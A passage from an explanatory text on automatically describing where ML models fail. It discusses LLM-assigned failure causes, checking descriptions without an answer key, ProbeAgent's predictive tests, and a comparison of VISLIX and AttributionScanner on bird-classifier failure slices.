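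Descriptions also look better supported than they are when they share the same mistakes. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Claude Opus 5 assigned one of eleven causes to each of 8,573 failures. The assigned causes depended strongly on the subject of the task, but hardly at all on which of the 24 models had failed. The models may fail for the same reasons, since they learn from similar data, but the same pattern would appear if Claude Opus 5 inferred the cause mostly from the question. To distinguish between these explanations, people could label a sample of the failures without seeing Claude's answers.

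An evaluator can reduce the risk by having models from different developers, trained on different data, describe the failures. Agreement between these models is still limited evidence, so a person should look at some of the images on which they agree.

### No answer key for natural failures

Nobody knows all the weaknesses of an ordinary model, so researchers have to check automatic descriptions against substitutes, such as planted weaknesses or expert explanations. Planted weaknesses, like those in SAIA's artificial models, are usually simpler than natural ones. Expert explanations may be subjective or incomplete, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) points out for research on the inner workings of networks. The paper adds that a language model may reproduce a published finding from memory or by guessing. Waterbirds appears in hundreds of papers, so an agent trained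 on them could name the background as the problem without running any experiments.

A description can also be tested without an answer key, by using it to predict new failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) does this for language agents. It turns each explanation of a failure into new tasks that keep the suspected condition but change everything else, then checks whether the same agent repeats the mistake. It produced 536 descriptions of failure modes, each with examples, from 1,244 explained failures. The equivalent for an image model is the test on new photographs described earlier.

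Such predictions can show that a description is wrong, but they can't reveal weaknesses the software has missed. In the VISLIX study, one expert noticed a dense region on the map of failures that the program had not reported. It contained people with horses, and the detector's precision there was only 0.32. Yan and colleagues also compared VISLIX with AttributionScanner, a tool that clusters pictures by the regions a model attends to. On the same bird classifier, VISLIX reported five slices with an accuracy below 70% and AttributionScanner reported seven, with little overlap. One of VISLIX's slices showed towhees in forests, landbirds that the dataset wrongly labels as waterbirds. If the other slices are real weaknesses, each tool missed most of those the other found.
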